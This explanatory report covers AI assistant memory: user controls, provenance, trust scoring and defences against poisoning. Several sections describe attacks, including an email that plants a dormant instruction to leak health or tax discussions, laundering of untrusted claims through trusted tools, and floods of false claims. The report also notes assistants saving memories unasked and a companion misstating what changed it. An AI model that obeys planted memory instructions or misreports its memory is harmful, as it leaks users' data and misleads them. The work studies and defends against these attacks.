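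One user wanted the companion to ask before using a memory, while others cared more about inspecting and editing what it had stored. A person could want both kinds of control.

Guo and colleagues used the interviews to write instructions for the model, called Reconsider. The model checks whether each memory is still true, whether the user would permit its use, whether it would improve the reply, whether this is the right moment to use it, and how much can be concluded from it. The model then ignores the memory, uses it silently, mentions it, or asks the user first. Two AI judges compared 400 pairs of replies and chose those written with Reconsider more often, by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. No users judged the replies, and the two AI judges often disagreed.

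The interviews also show a conflict between keeping a conversation natural and letting users check it. Several users liked it when a companion continued a shared story without announcing that it remembered. But without an announcement, users can't tell that a stored entry shaped the reply. A small marker beside the reply could show this without interrupting the conversation.

### What each interface feature lets a user detect

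Assistants can show users their memory in several ways, and each helps with different errors.

| Feature | What the user can detect | What the user can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Notice at saving | That the assistant saved something, and bad wording if the notice includes the text | Later merges, and entries written in the background |
| Approval before saving | A false or planted entry before it affects an answer | A fact that stops being true later |
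| List of entries | Entries the user didn't know about | Anything stored that the list leaves out |
| Marker on an answer | Which entry may have shaped the answer | Whether that entry is right |
| Link to the original conversation | A lost "may", or a claim credited to the wrong person | The user's own mistake, or anything in a deleted chat |
| Date | That an entry may be out of date | Whether anything has changed since |

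In the penicillin example, a notice reading only "Memory updated" would not reveal that the assistant had dropped the sister's doubt. Asking the user to approve the memory would work better, because they would see the new wording while they still remembered saying "thinks" and "may". By October, they may have forgotten those words. A list would then show a plausible sentence about an allergy. A marker would show that the assistant had used it, and a date would show that it was seven months old, but only the link would lead the user back to the original doubt.

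Zhang and colleagues recommend combining these features. New entries would wait for the user to approve, edit or reject them, and each would include a note of its origin. The assistant would also ask the user what to do when new information contradicts an entry.

#### What current products show

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that ChatGPT made 95% of 7,051 memory updates without a request from the user. Dash and colleagues found much the same in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. The newer paper contrasts its finding with OpenAI's help page from around February 2026, which read, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers."

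A list can help users find these automatic entries, but it may be incomplete. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) compared what commercial assistants displayed in their memory lists with what they revealed when questioned. Questions about specific attributes revealed 21.2% more stored information than the lists did, and 19.0% more than general questions about what the assistant remembered. Some of this gap may arise because a specific question can also prompt a search of old chats. Caswell reports in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* that OpenAI admits users also can't see all of ChatGPT's newer background memory.

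ChatGPT now also has a form of the marker. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees had complained that ChatGPT announced new memories but didn't show which ones it used. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a feature that shows what information helped personalise a response and lets users edit that information (*Memory sources and more personalized responses in ChatGPT*, 2026). This should help users find a suspicious entry, but it doesn't show how the answer would have differed without that entry.

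### Why asking the assistant proves little

A user who wonders whether memory influenced an answer may ask the assistant. The model then writes a new reply from the text in its context window, without any record of how much each memory entry affected the earlier answer. It can't report an entry that the product has since removed from the window. It can quote an entry that is still there, but this shows only that the entry was available.

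Asking the assistant again doesn't help users check a memory much either. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models describe themselves very consistently, but that their descriptions fit other models about as well as they fit the model being described. A model can therefore give the same answer every time without having any special knowledge of its own behaviour. The study tested general self-descriptions, not questions about a particular memory.

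Logs can reveal memory faults that users can't find by talking to an assistant. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) examined Lita, an AI companion that kept notes in Japanese about its users and itself. Lita claimed that its users had changed it. Its software was supposed to strengthen a note about Lita when the note shared at least three words with another. But the software used spaces to separate words, and Japanese text doesn't normally have them, so it treated each note as a single word and never found a match. As a result, every prompt contained the eight oldest surviving notes instead of the best-established ones. Lita's separate store of facts worked properly. Users gave Lita credit for its recall and didn't endorse its claim that they had changed it, but they couldn't have found the cause of the fault by asking Lita.

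A better test is to ask the original question several times with memory on and several times with it off. Repetition matters because a model's answers vary even when the memory setting stays the same.

*Remembered as Brief* (2026) measured how often answers left out information that the user needed for a decision. In some tests, the user had made a passing remark in an earlier, unrelated chat, for example about organising a garage. The five models turned the remark into a stored note about the user in 78% to 100% of cases. Gemini then left out important information in about 30% of its answers, compared with 16% when there was no earlier chat.

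But the remark didn't cause most of this increase. Gemini still left out important information 27% of the time when the earlier chat contained no such remark. The remark itself had a clear effect only on DeepSeek. A user reading one answer could hardly have noticed the omissions, because missing information leaves no visible error.

### Do sources, explanations and hedges help?

Markers and links will reduce over-reliance only if people use them well. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight ordinary factual questions each, along with answers from an invented AI system called Theta. Participants didn't know that half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

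The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last column averages their accuracy across right and wrong answers.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right (%) | Agreed when Theta was wrong (%) | Participants' overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67 | 78 | 45 |
| Explanation | 78 | 83 | 48 |
| Sources | 73 | 68 | 53 |
| Both | 80 | 77 | 52 |

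Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, but even with sources, people accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, which explains why participants often agreed with wrong answers even when Theta gave only the answer.

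Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click. The sources were generally accurate, so many people who accepted Theta's wrong answer could have found the correct information by clicking. Participants chose whether to click, so the difference may be partly because those who clicked were more careful.

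Contradictions helped people notice errors. When an explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, 70% of people agreed with Theta, compared with 83% when it didn't. For example, one explanation included both the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and population figures that put the share at about half. A false memory usually produces no such contradiction, because the assistant bases a consistent answer on it.

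Kim and colleagues review experiments in which AI answers had their uncertain parts highlighted or included phrases expressing doubt. They report that some of these expressions of uncertainty helped people rely on AI appropriately, while others didn't. An assistant that kept the sister's "thinks she may be" might therefore make its user more cautious, but the effect probably depends on the wording.

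None of these experiments tested memory, and Kim and colleagues switched off ChatGPT's memory when they prepared Theta's answers. A link to an old chat shows only what someone said, so it isn't independent evidence in the way that an encyclopedia link is for a fact about Brazil. A marker such as "based on what you told me in March" could work more like an explanation than a source, making a false answer more convincing. Testing this would require comparing true and false entries, with and without the marker.

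### Recall tied to a recording

Some systems link every answer to its source. Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *REMORA*, describe a voice assistant for people with memory problems. With consent, REMORA records conversations and turns them into text. It then extracts details that may matter later, such as an appointment or where someone put a document. Each record has seven parts:

m = {t, s, x, a, e, z, c}

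Here t is the time, s is the speaker, x is the exact words of the transcript, and a is the summary. The embedding e helps REMORA find the summary, z is the people, tags and tasks mentioned, and c points to the part of the transcript the record came from.

When the user asks a question, REMORA retrieves records and instructs a language model to answer only from them. The reply includes the time and the conversation it came from. If no record supports an answer, REMORA should decline to give one. Correcting a record creates a new version and keeps the old one. Deleting a record also removes its embedding, its links to other records and any citations to it.

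In the penicillin example, this design would let the user reread the sister's doubt. It also records the speaker separately from the claim, so the user could tell a doctor's instruction from a relative's guess.

But a citation can't correct a bad transcript. Jawaid and colleagues found that the speech recogniser got about 6% of words wrong in clear recordings and 11% in the noisiest ones. It mostly replaced words and rarely left them out, so the transcript could still read smoothly. The researchers suggest that users can guard against these errors by reading the exact words behind a summary. That would reveal a summary that misstates the transcript. But if the recogniser wrote "fifteen" for "fifty", both would contain the error, and the user would need to hear the original audio to catch it.

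Jawaid and colleagues haven't yet measured how often REMORA finds the right record, gives an answer that matches it, or correctly declines to answer. In a pilot with ten people with memory difficulties, direct questions usually retrieved relevant records, but the scenarios were short and scripted.

### Ignored controls and too many prompts

All these features require effort from users, who may ignore the controls or approve requests without reading them. The evidence partly supports this objection. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a source, and few of the people Xu and colleagues tested found the memory settings.

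Those two results have different causes, because people who don't click on a visible source have chosen not to check, an option that people who can't find the settings don't have. Xu and colleagues' participants did try to control the assistant's memory, mostly by typing a request into the chat. If the assistant only says it will forget something, users can't tell whether anything has changed, so a product could show the entry it would delete and then confirm the deletion.

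There is less evidence that memory prompts tire people out. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that more control can mean more mental effort and "privacy fatigue". FENCE was meant to reduce effort by letting people set rules once, but the improvement in mental effort ratings was not statistically significant. Each participant used it for one session of about an hour, so the study couldn't show whether they would tire of it over several months. None of the users Guo and colleagues interviewed objected to a companion asking before it used a memory, but only one explicitly requested it.

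The number of approval prompts would depend on the product. The 65 people with saved memories in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* had about 32 entries each, and all had held at least 100 conversations. Asking them to approve every entry would have produced, on average, less than one prompt for every three conversations. That seems bearable, but a background system that constantly rewrites its memory could produce far more.

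Careless approval can also do harm. If a user clicks "accept" on a false entry without reading it, the product may treat the entry as confirmed by the user, which will make it harder to question later. One way to limit both problems is to save low-risk entries, such as dinner preferences, without asking and request approval only for those that could cause serious harm if wrong, such as an allergy or a new payment address. The request should show the user's original words beside the proposed entry, so that the user can compare them without remembering the conversation.

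## How to make trust in memory depend on evidence

A memory system can give some entries more weight than others. Under conditional trust, four things determine how far an entry may influence an answer or action: where it came from, how old it is, what independent evidence agrees with it, and how much harm a mistake would do.

Suppose an assistant has saved a supplier's new bank account number from an email. The number has a 95% chance of being right, and asking the user about it costs $1 in time. If a wrong number in a draft would take $2 worth of work to fix, using it unchecked has an expected cost of 0.05 × $2 = $0.10, so asking isn't worthwhile. If a wrong payment would lose $5,000, the expected cost is $250, and the assistant should ask. The chance that an entry is right depends on its origin, age and corroboration.

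Blanket distrust ignores both numbers, which is why Kwon's agents passed every request to a person when told not to trust memory. Filtering for suspicious wording has a different weakness, because the attacker chooses the words. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, had language models score memories from 0 to 100 for maliciousness and varied the threshold at which the system blocked them. The only threshold that stopped every disguised attack also blocked every legitimate action. The strictest threshold that allowed every legitimate action let 26% of the attacks through.

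Other tests of filters had similar results. Torres and colleagues tested a filter based on GPT-5.4 mini that caught 85% of planted messages phrased as orders but only 6% of those phrased as polite statements. Filters can also block too much. Two of the four that Dash and colleagues tested flagged about half of the harmless inputs, and retraining on examples of memory poisoning helped only modestly.

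### Checks before writing

The earliest place to stop a bad entry is before the system saves it. Torres and colleagues built a defence called AM-Sentry, in which a language model judges each proposed entry under one of three policies. The loosest asks only whether the entry will be useful. The middle one has the judge score four features from 0 to 1 and combines them:

usefulness = 0.6 × (future use) + 0.4 × (reliability)

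danger = (how much it resembles an instruction) × (1 − source score)

The system saves an entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its danger is below 0.6. An instruction from an untrusted sender has a danger score of 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, so the system rejects it. But contact details score only 0.1 for resembling an instruction, so a new email address from the same sender has a danger score of 0.08. If the judge rates the address as essential but unreliable, its usefulness is 0.6, and the system saves it. The system would therefore save the false colleague's address in the researchers' example.

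In the tests, this policy still saved at least 70% of the planted messages with GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The strictest policy uses a seven-point checklist and a second judge that looks for signs that an attacker has manipulated the first judge. It saved an average of 15% with the three stronger models, but 77% with the small Llama 3.1 8B. Checking entries again when the system retrieved them brought overall attack success below 12% with the stronger models and to 20% with Llama.

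The defence reduced answer quality only slightly in a simulated working week. For one agent that the researchers describe in detail, the quality score fell by at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 with most models. It fell more with Llama because Llama blocked many legitimate entries. Torres and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about the defence, and they chose the weights in the formulas by intuition.

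Checks on what gets written to memory can keep out commands and material from unknown senders. They are less effective against plausible false statements, and they can't stop a true entry from going out of date. Lin and colleagues also separate permission to save an entry from permission to act on it, which needs its own check later.

### Provenance attached to each entry

That later check requires knowing where the entry came from. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a memory system that records who wrote each entry, when, from what material, and which earlier entries influenced it. The writer signs each entry cryptographically, so nobody without the writer's key can forge an entry in that writer's name.

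A signature alone doesn't protect against an agent saving a summary of a malicious web page, because the agent really is the author and the signature is valid. In a scripted test with three kinds of attack, signatures alone stopped only one, while signatures combined with the record of influence stopped all three. The test fixed the attacker's behaviour and used no live model, so it shows that the mechanism works as designed but doesn't measure how often it would succeed in practice.

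Provenance, the record of where a memory came from, lets a system treat a web page's claim differently from the user's own statement. It also helps investigators trace a memory back to its source, although that source may still be wrong.

### Provenance-capped belief updating

A system can also use provenance to decide how much a new claim should change what it already holds. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tests a memory that keeps a probability for each possible answer to a question, such as which database a project uses. When a claim arrives, the system updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, giving the claim a reliability r between 0 and 1:

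r = min(source score, content score)

The source score depends on the channel, so a user might score high and a web page low. The content score depends on the wording, so "confirmed" scores higher than "I think". Because r is the lower of the two, hedged wording can reduce trust in a good source, but confident wording can't raise r above the source score. Singh's system gave an average content score of 0.96 to false claims written in an authoritative style, so the content score alone would not have protected against them.

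Suppose there are two possible answers, PostgreSQL (true) and MongoDB (false), which start out equally likely. With two answers, each claim multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by r/(1 − r). The user mentions PostgreSQL four times, a little tentatively, with a source score of 0.9 and a content score of 0.6. Each mention has r = 0.6 and multiplies the odds by 1.5, so the final odds are 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, in favor of PostgreSQL.

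The assistant then reads a web page containing the sentence "Confirmed: the project has moved to MongoDB." Its content score is 0.96 and its source score is 0.2.

- If the system uses only the content score, the claim multiplies MongoDB's odds by 0.96/0.04 = 24. MongoDB moves ahead by about 5 to 1.
- If it uses the lower score, the claim multiplies MongoDB's odds by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. PostgreSQL's lead grows to about 20 to 1.

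Singh simulated a flood of such claims against a belief supported by four trusted claims, running 400 trials for each combination. The false claims came through a channel with a source score of 0.2. The table shows how often they changed the system's answer.

| How the system settles conflicts | 1 false claim (%) | 3 (%) | 10 (%) | 50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the newest claim | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
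| Go with the majority | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trust confident wording | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Use the lower of the two scores | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The flood fails because an r of 0.2 means the source is assumed to be wrong 80% of the time, so each repetition counts against the claim. With two possible answers, a claim has no effect at r = 0.5. Singh found that the defence worked against any number of claims from channels scoring 0.5 or less and failed above about 0.55. By the same formula, a claim has no effect at r = 1/3 when there are three possible answers, so a flood through a channel scoring 0.4 could eventually succeed.

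This feature also makes the rule reject true corrections from poor sources. When Singh sent correct updates through a channel scoring 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% when there was a lot of conflicting information.

Hedged claims have the same problem. If "my sister thinks she may be allergic to penicillin" had a content score of 0.25, a system choosing between "allergic" and "not allergic" would go from even odds to 3 to 1 against an allergy. A safer version would keep r at or above the neutral point, so that a weak claim would have no effect instead of counting as evidence for the opposite.

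Singh assigned the source scores by hand and tested the defence only in simulations and on a small coding assistant. Belief updating also adds little when sources rarely conflict. On part of a standard test of long conversations, keeping the newest value did about as well as belief updating.

### Why derived entries must inherit low trust

The cap fails if a claim can enter memory with a higher source score than its original source has. Suppose a search tool with a source score of 0.9 repeats a claim from the MongoDB page. If the new entry takes the tool's score, r rises from 0.2 to 0.9, and the claim multiplies MongoDB's odds by 9, which is enough to outweigh the user's four mentions.

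When Singh routed false claims through a trusted intermediary, they succeeded every time. They always failed when each repeated claim kept the low score of its original source. A derived entry should therefore score no higher than its least trusted source:

source score of a derived entry = min(source scores of everything it came from)

Singh simulated this inheritance but did not build the software needed to trace claims through real tools.

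Louck uses the term "laundering" for losing the record that information came from an untrusted source, and describes two other ways it can happen. An agent can summarise a web page in its own words, or an attacker can plant several copies of a claim so that they seem to confirm one another. Louck's system, TMA-NM, assigns low trust to every summary of untrusted material and to the output of any tool that received such material. It also does not count untrusted copies as confirmation.

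MemLineage passes low trust on to a new entry only when an older low-trust entry strongly influenced it. This protects more of the useful entries, but it relies on an estimate of each influence's strength. Ouyang and Hou model a judge whose estimate is 0.9 at the first rewriting and shrinks by 30% with each later one, reaching about 0.22 (0.9 × 0.7⁴) at the fifth. A system that ignored influences below 0.3 would then miss the connection and fail to mark the new entry as low-trust.

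Inheritance can also spread distrust too far. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, tested a memory system that merged users' statements with claims from outside documents on the same topic. The merged entry took the lower trust level and the earlier expiry date, so users' direct statements lost their higher trust level. Models then asked for the same details again. Motwani's stricter version avoided this by never merging trusted entries with untrusted ones.

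### Limits on what an entry may authorise

A system can keep an uncertain entry without letting it trigger an action. In TMA-NM, claims from the user or a trusted tool may authorise an action. The agent's own notes may inform its answers, while outside material may appear in an answer with its source but cannot authorise an action. Software outside the language model enforces these limits, so they hold even if the model accepts the entry as true.

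Louck compared this design with versions of earlier defences on eight models. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, and how often the system carried out a legitimate action on its own when the only support for that action was an unconfirmed outside claim.

| Defence | Direct attacks (%) | Laundered attacks (%) | Legitimate but unconfirmed actions carried out automatically (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
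| None | 84 | 68 | 100 |
| Scoring the content | 0 | 68 | 100 |
| Tracking influence between entries | 0 | 47 | 0 |
| Tracking untrusted data within one session | 84 | 68 | 100 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Louck describes this as full usefulness because TMA-NM allowed every legitimate action that independent sources had confirmed. However, as the last column shows, TMA-NM still had to ask the user about every legitimate action without such confirmation.

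These limits cover actions such as payments and sending data, but false memories can still bias an answer. The limits wouldn't stop the penicillin entry, because the assistant can do harm just by repeating it. For medical and other high-stakes answers, the system would need to treat giving advice as a consequential action.

#### Labels and enforcement

Earlier tests disagreed about whether showing a model a label is enough. Motwani compared labels alone with enforced limits, using six models in a simulated office assistant that handled 60 sessions of work. The outside documents contained a total of 150 planted items for each model.

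With labels alone, the attack success rate was at most 1% for four models, but 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for Llama 4 Maverick. Labels worked best when a model had both a trusted and an untrusted entry available. If it used one, it always chose the trusted one. The models differed when a request called for an action and they had only untrusted entries. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never used those entries, while Llama used them in 347 of 349 cases.

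Labels can also help with outdated entries. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) reports that, on safety-related tasks, removing the label from an outdated note made models of every size rely on it more, while making its source sound official had little effect.

#### Permissions that nobody gave

An agent's memory can also end up containing a permission that nobody granted, even without an attacker. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) traces this to agents either treating someone's restatement of a rule as a change to it or failing to store a real change. Under TMA-NM's limits, a permission that existed only in the agent's notes could not authorise an action.

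They might not catch a genuine permission that the user later withdrew. If the withdrawal never reached memory, the original entry would still have a trusted origin. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) addresses a similar problem within a single session. Its system refuses an action unless it has all of the user's messages, complete and in their original order.

### A second source for consequential decisions

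In TMA-NM, an outside claim can lead to a consequential action only if two independent trusted sources, such as a company register and a bank, confirm the claim, or if the user approves the exact action. Each approval covers one tool, value and amount, and the system can use it only once. If the payee changes after the user approves a payment, the approval no longer applies. When Louck removed both routes, the success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 96% to 77%.

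A second source can stop an action based on a false or outdated entry, as the directory did in Kwon's access-control tests. Kwon concludes that no consequential decision should rest on a single memory. But the second source can be wrong too, and it helps less if both sources contain the same errors.

Suppose two registers each list the wrong account for 2% of suppliers. If their errors are independent, both are wrong for 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of suppliers. If one register copies the other, both are wrong for the same 2%, and the second adds no protection. A system can require three or more sources, but each extra source it requires makes it ask the user about more legitimate actions. For something only the user knows, such as a dinner preference, there may be no second source.

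### Rollback after contamination

If a false entry gets past these checks, someone has to remove it, along with any entries the assistant derived from it. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which agents repeatedly turned past work into new procedures. Removing the harmful procedures recovered little of the lost performance. Removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

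A broad deletion can also remove good entries. In *MemSecBench* (2026), attempts to repair a poisoned memory passed the test for removing the false material in 86.3% of cases, but the test for preserving legitimate memories in only 62.5%.

How much a deletion destroys depends partly on how the system wrote its notes, and short notes with few sources are easier to repair. Lin and colleagues tested LinEra, which makes everything derived from a deleted source unreadable. They deleted 1% of the messages in ten long conversations. When the system had summarised whole sessions, this erased 73% of its derived memories and cut its score on questions about the conversations from 27.8 to 13.8. When it had summarised four messages at a time, the deletion erased only 3.8% of the memories, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7.

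Recording where each memory came from (its provenance) makes precise repair possible. *memorywire* (2026) presents a test that scores a repair by how much false material it removes, how much useful material it preserves, and whether the false material returns. Doing nothing and deleting everything both score zero. Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored only 0.036, and provenance helped recovery most. Motwani found that withdrawing a malicious source worked only if the agent had preserved the record of that source when taking its own notes.

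*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a system that traces which plans and actions depended on a bad memory entry. The system keeps anything with independent support and redoes only the affected steps. This works only if someone has already identified the bad entry and the system recorded what depended on it. Some faults, especially those involving stale entries, also came back more often than after a fuller recomputation.

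Rolling memory back to an earlier copy repairs the assistant's records, but it can't unsend an email or recover a payment. It can also violate the user's privacy by bringing back something they have since deleted. Lin and colleagues therefore require that later deletions and changes in access still apply to the restored memory.

### What the defences cost in ordinary use

A defence can look good simply because it stops the assistant from doing much. In *Trojan Hippo*, Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) measured both security and usefulness in a simulated email assistant. In their attack, a single email plants an instruction that stays inactive until the user discusses a subject such as health or tax. The assistant then sends the attacker what the user wrote. The researchers used an automated search to adapt the email to each defence.

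The table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a memory that stored excerpts of past conversations, after 100 harmless sessions. There were 20 test cases, so each is worth five percentage points. Task success is the average across seven kinds of work.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded (%) | Task success (%) | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 99 | None |
| Save only the user's messages | 5 | 89 | Recalling the assistant's earlier answers |
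| Save nothing after the assistant reads the inbox | 5 | 71 | Remembering information from those sessions |
| Store excerpts of at most 80 characters | 30 | 89 | Small losses across several kinds of work |
| Block sending after contact with untrusted material | 0 | 71 | Reading email and then sending one |

The last defence offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model, but it removes one of the main reasons to have an email assistant. An assistant that never sends anything would lose much less from this defence. An average of 71% doesn't show this difference, because a defence can leave most kinds of work untouched and make one impossible.

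Motwani's limits are less restrictive because the user can approve an outside claim, which the system then stores as the user's own statement. The next table gives the attack success rate for each model, then the share of requests the model completed correctly without involving the user when there was no attack.

| Model | Attacks: no defence (%) | Attacks: labels only (%) | Attacks: enforced limits (%) | Completed alone: no defence (%) | Completed alone: labels only (%) | Completed alone: enforced limits (%) |
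|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93 | 67 | 5 | 100 | 93 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41 | 1 | 0 | 95 | 82 | 86 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28 | 15 | 0 | 98 | 90 | 86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 70 | 86 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 89 | 75 | 86 |

Enforced limits had less of a downside than labels alone for four of the six models. This is partly because the enforced version also kept trusted and untrusted entries separate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of enforcement.

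The 86% figure reflects the design of the simulated office, where 15 of the 35 legitimate details came only from outside documents. Each of those details required one exchange with the user. An assistant that learns mostly from its user would ask less often, and one that manages a busy inbox might ask more. Motwani's attacks also followed fixed templates, so a determined attacker might do better.

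### Forged labels and careless approvals

All of these designs depend on correct provenance. Louck's guarantee holds only if the system identifies each channel correctly. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the system labels that tool's false claims as trusted. Signatures don't help if the attacker controls the signing key. Requiring two sources limits the damage only if the system applies that requirement to claims from trusted tools, but TMA-NM normally lets those claims authorise actions directly.

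It is easier to prevent provenance from being lost than from being forged. Louck keeps the record of each entry's authority outside the text, so a model that rewrites the text can't erase it. In a test with Mem0, attack success fell from 50% to zero, and the system allowed 95 of 96 legitimate actions, the same number as without the defence. TMA-NM also links its log entries so that later changes are detectable. Such protection still appears uncommon. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found little reporting of records that reveal tampering.

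The objection about convenience is harder to dismiss, because people use memory to avoid repeating themselves. Frequent questions can also lead to careless approvals. Motwani varied how often a simulated user approved a planted claim. Attacks on Llama succeeded 15% of the time when the user approved half of the planted claims, and never when the user rejected them all. The success rate stayed at zero for the three models that declined to use untrusted entries for actions, because they never asked the user to approve a planted claim.

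A system can also wait to ask about an entry until an action depends on it. In Motwani's design, an assistant can use an untrusted account number in a draft without approval, but it needs approval to pay that account, and the request shows where the number came from. With the penicillin entry, an assistant could likewise mention the sister's suspicion in casual conversation but ask about a test before discussing which antibiotic she can take.
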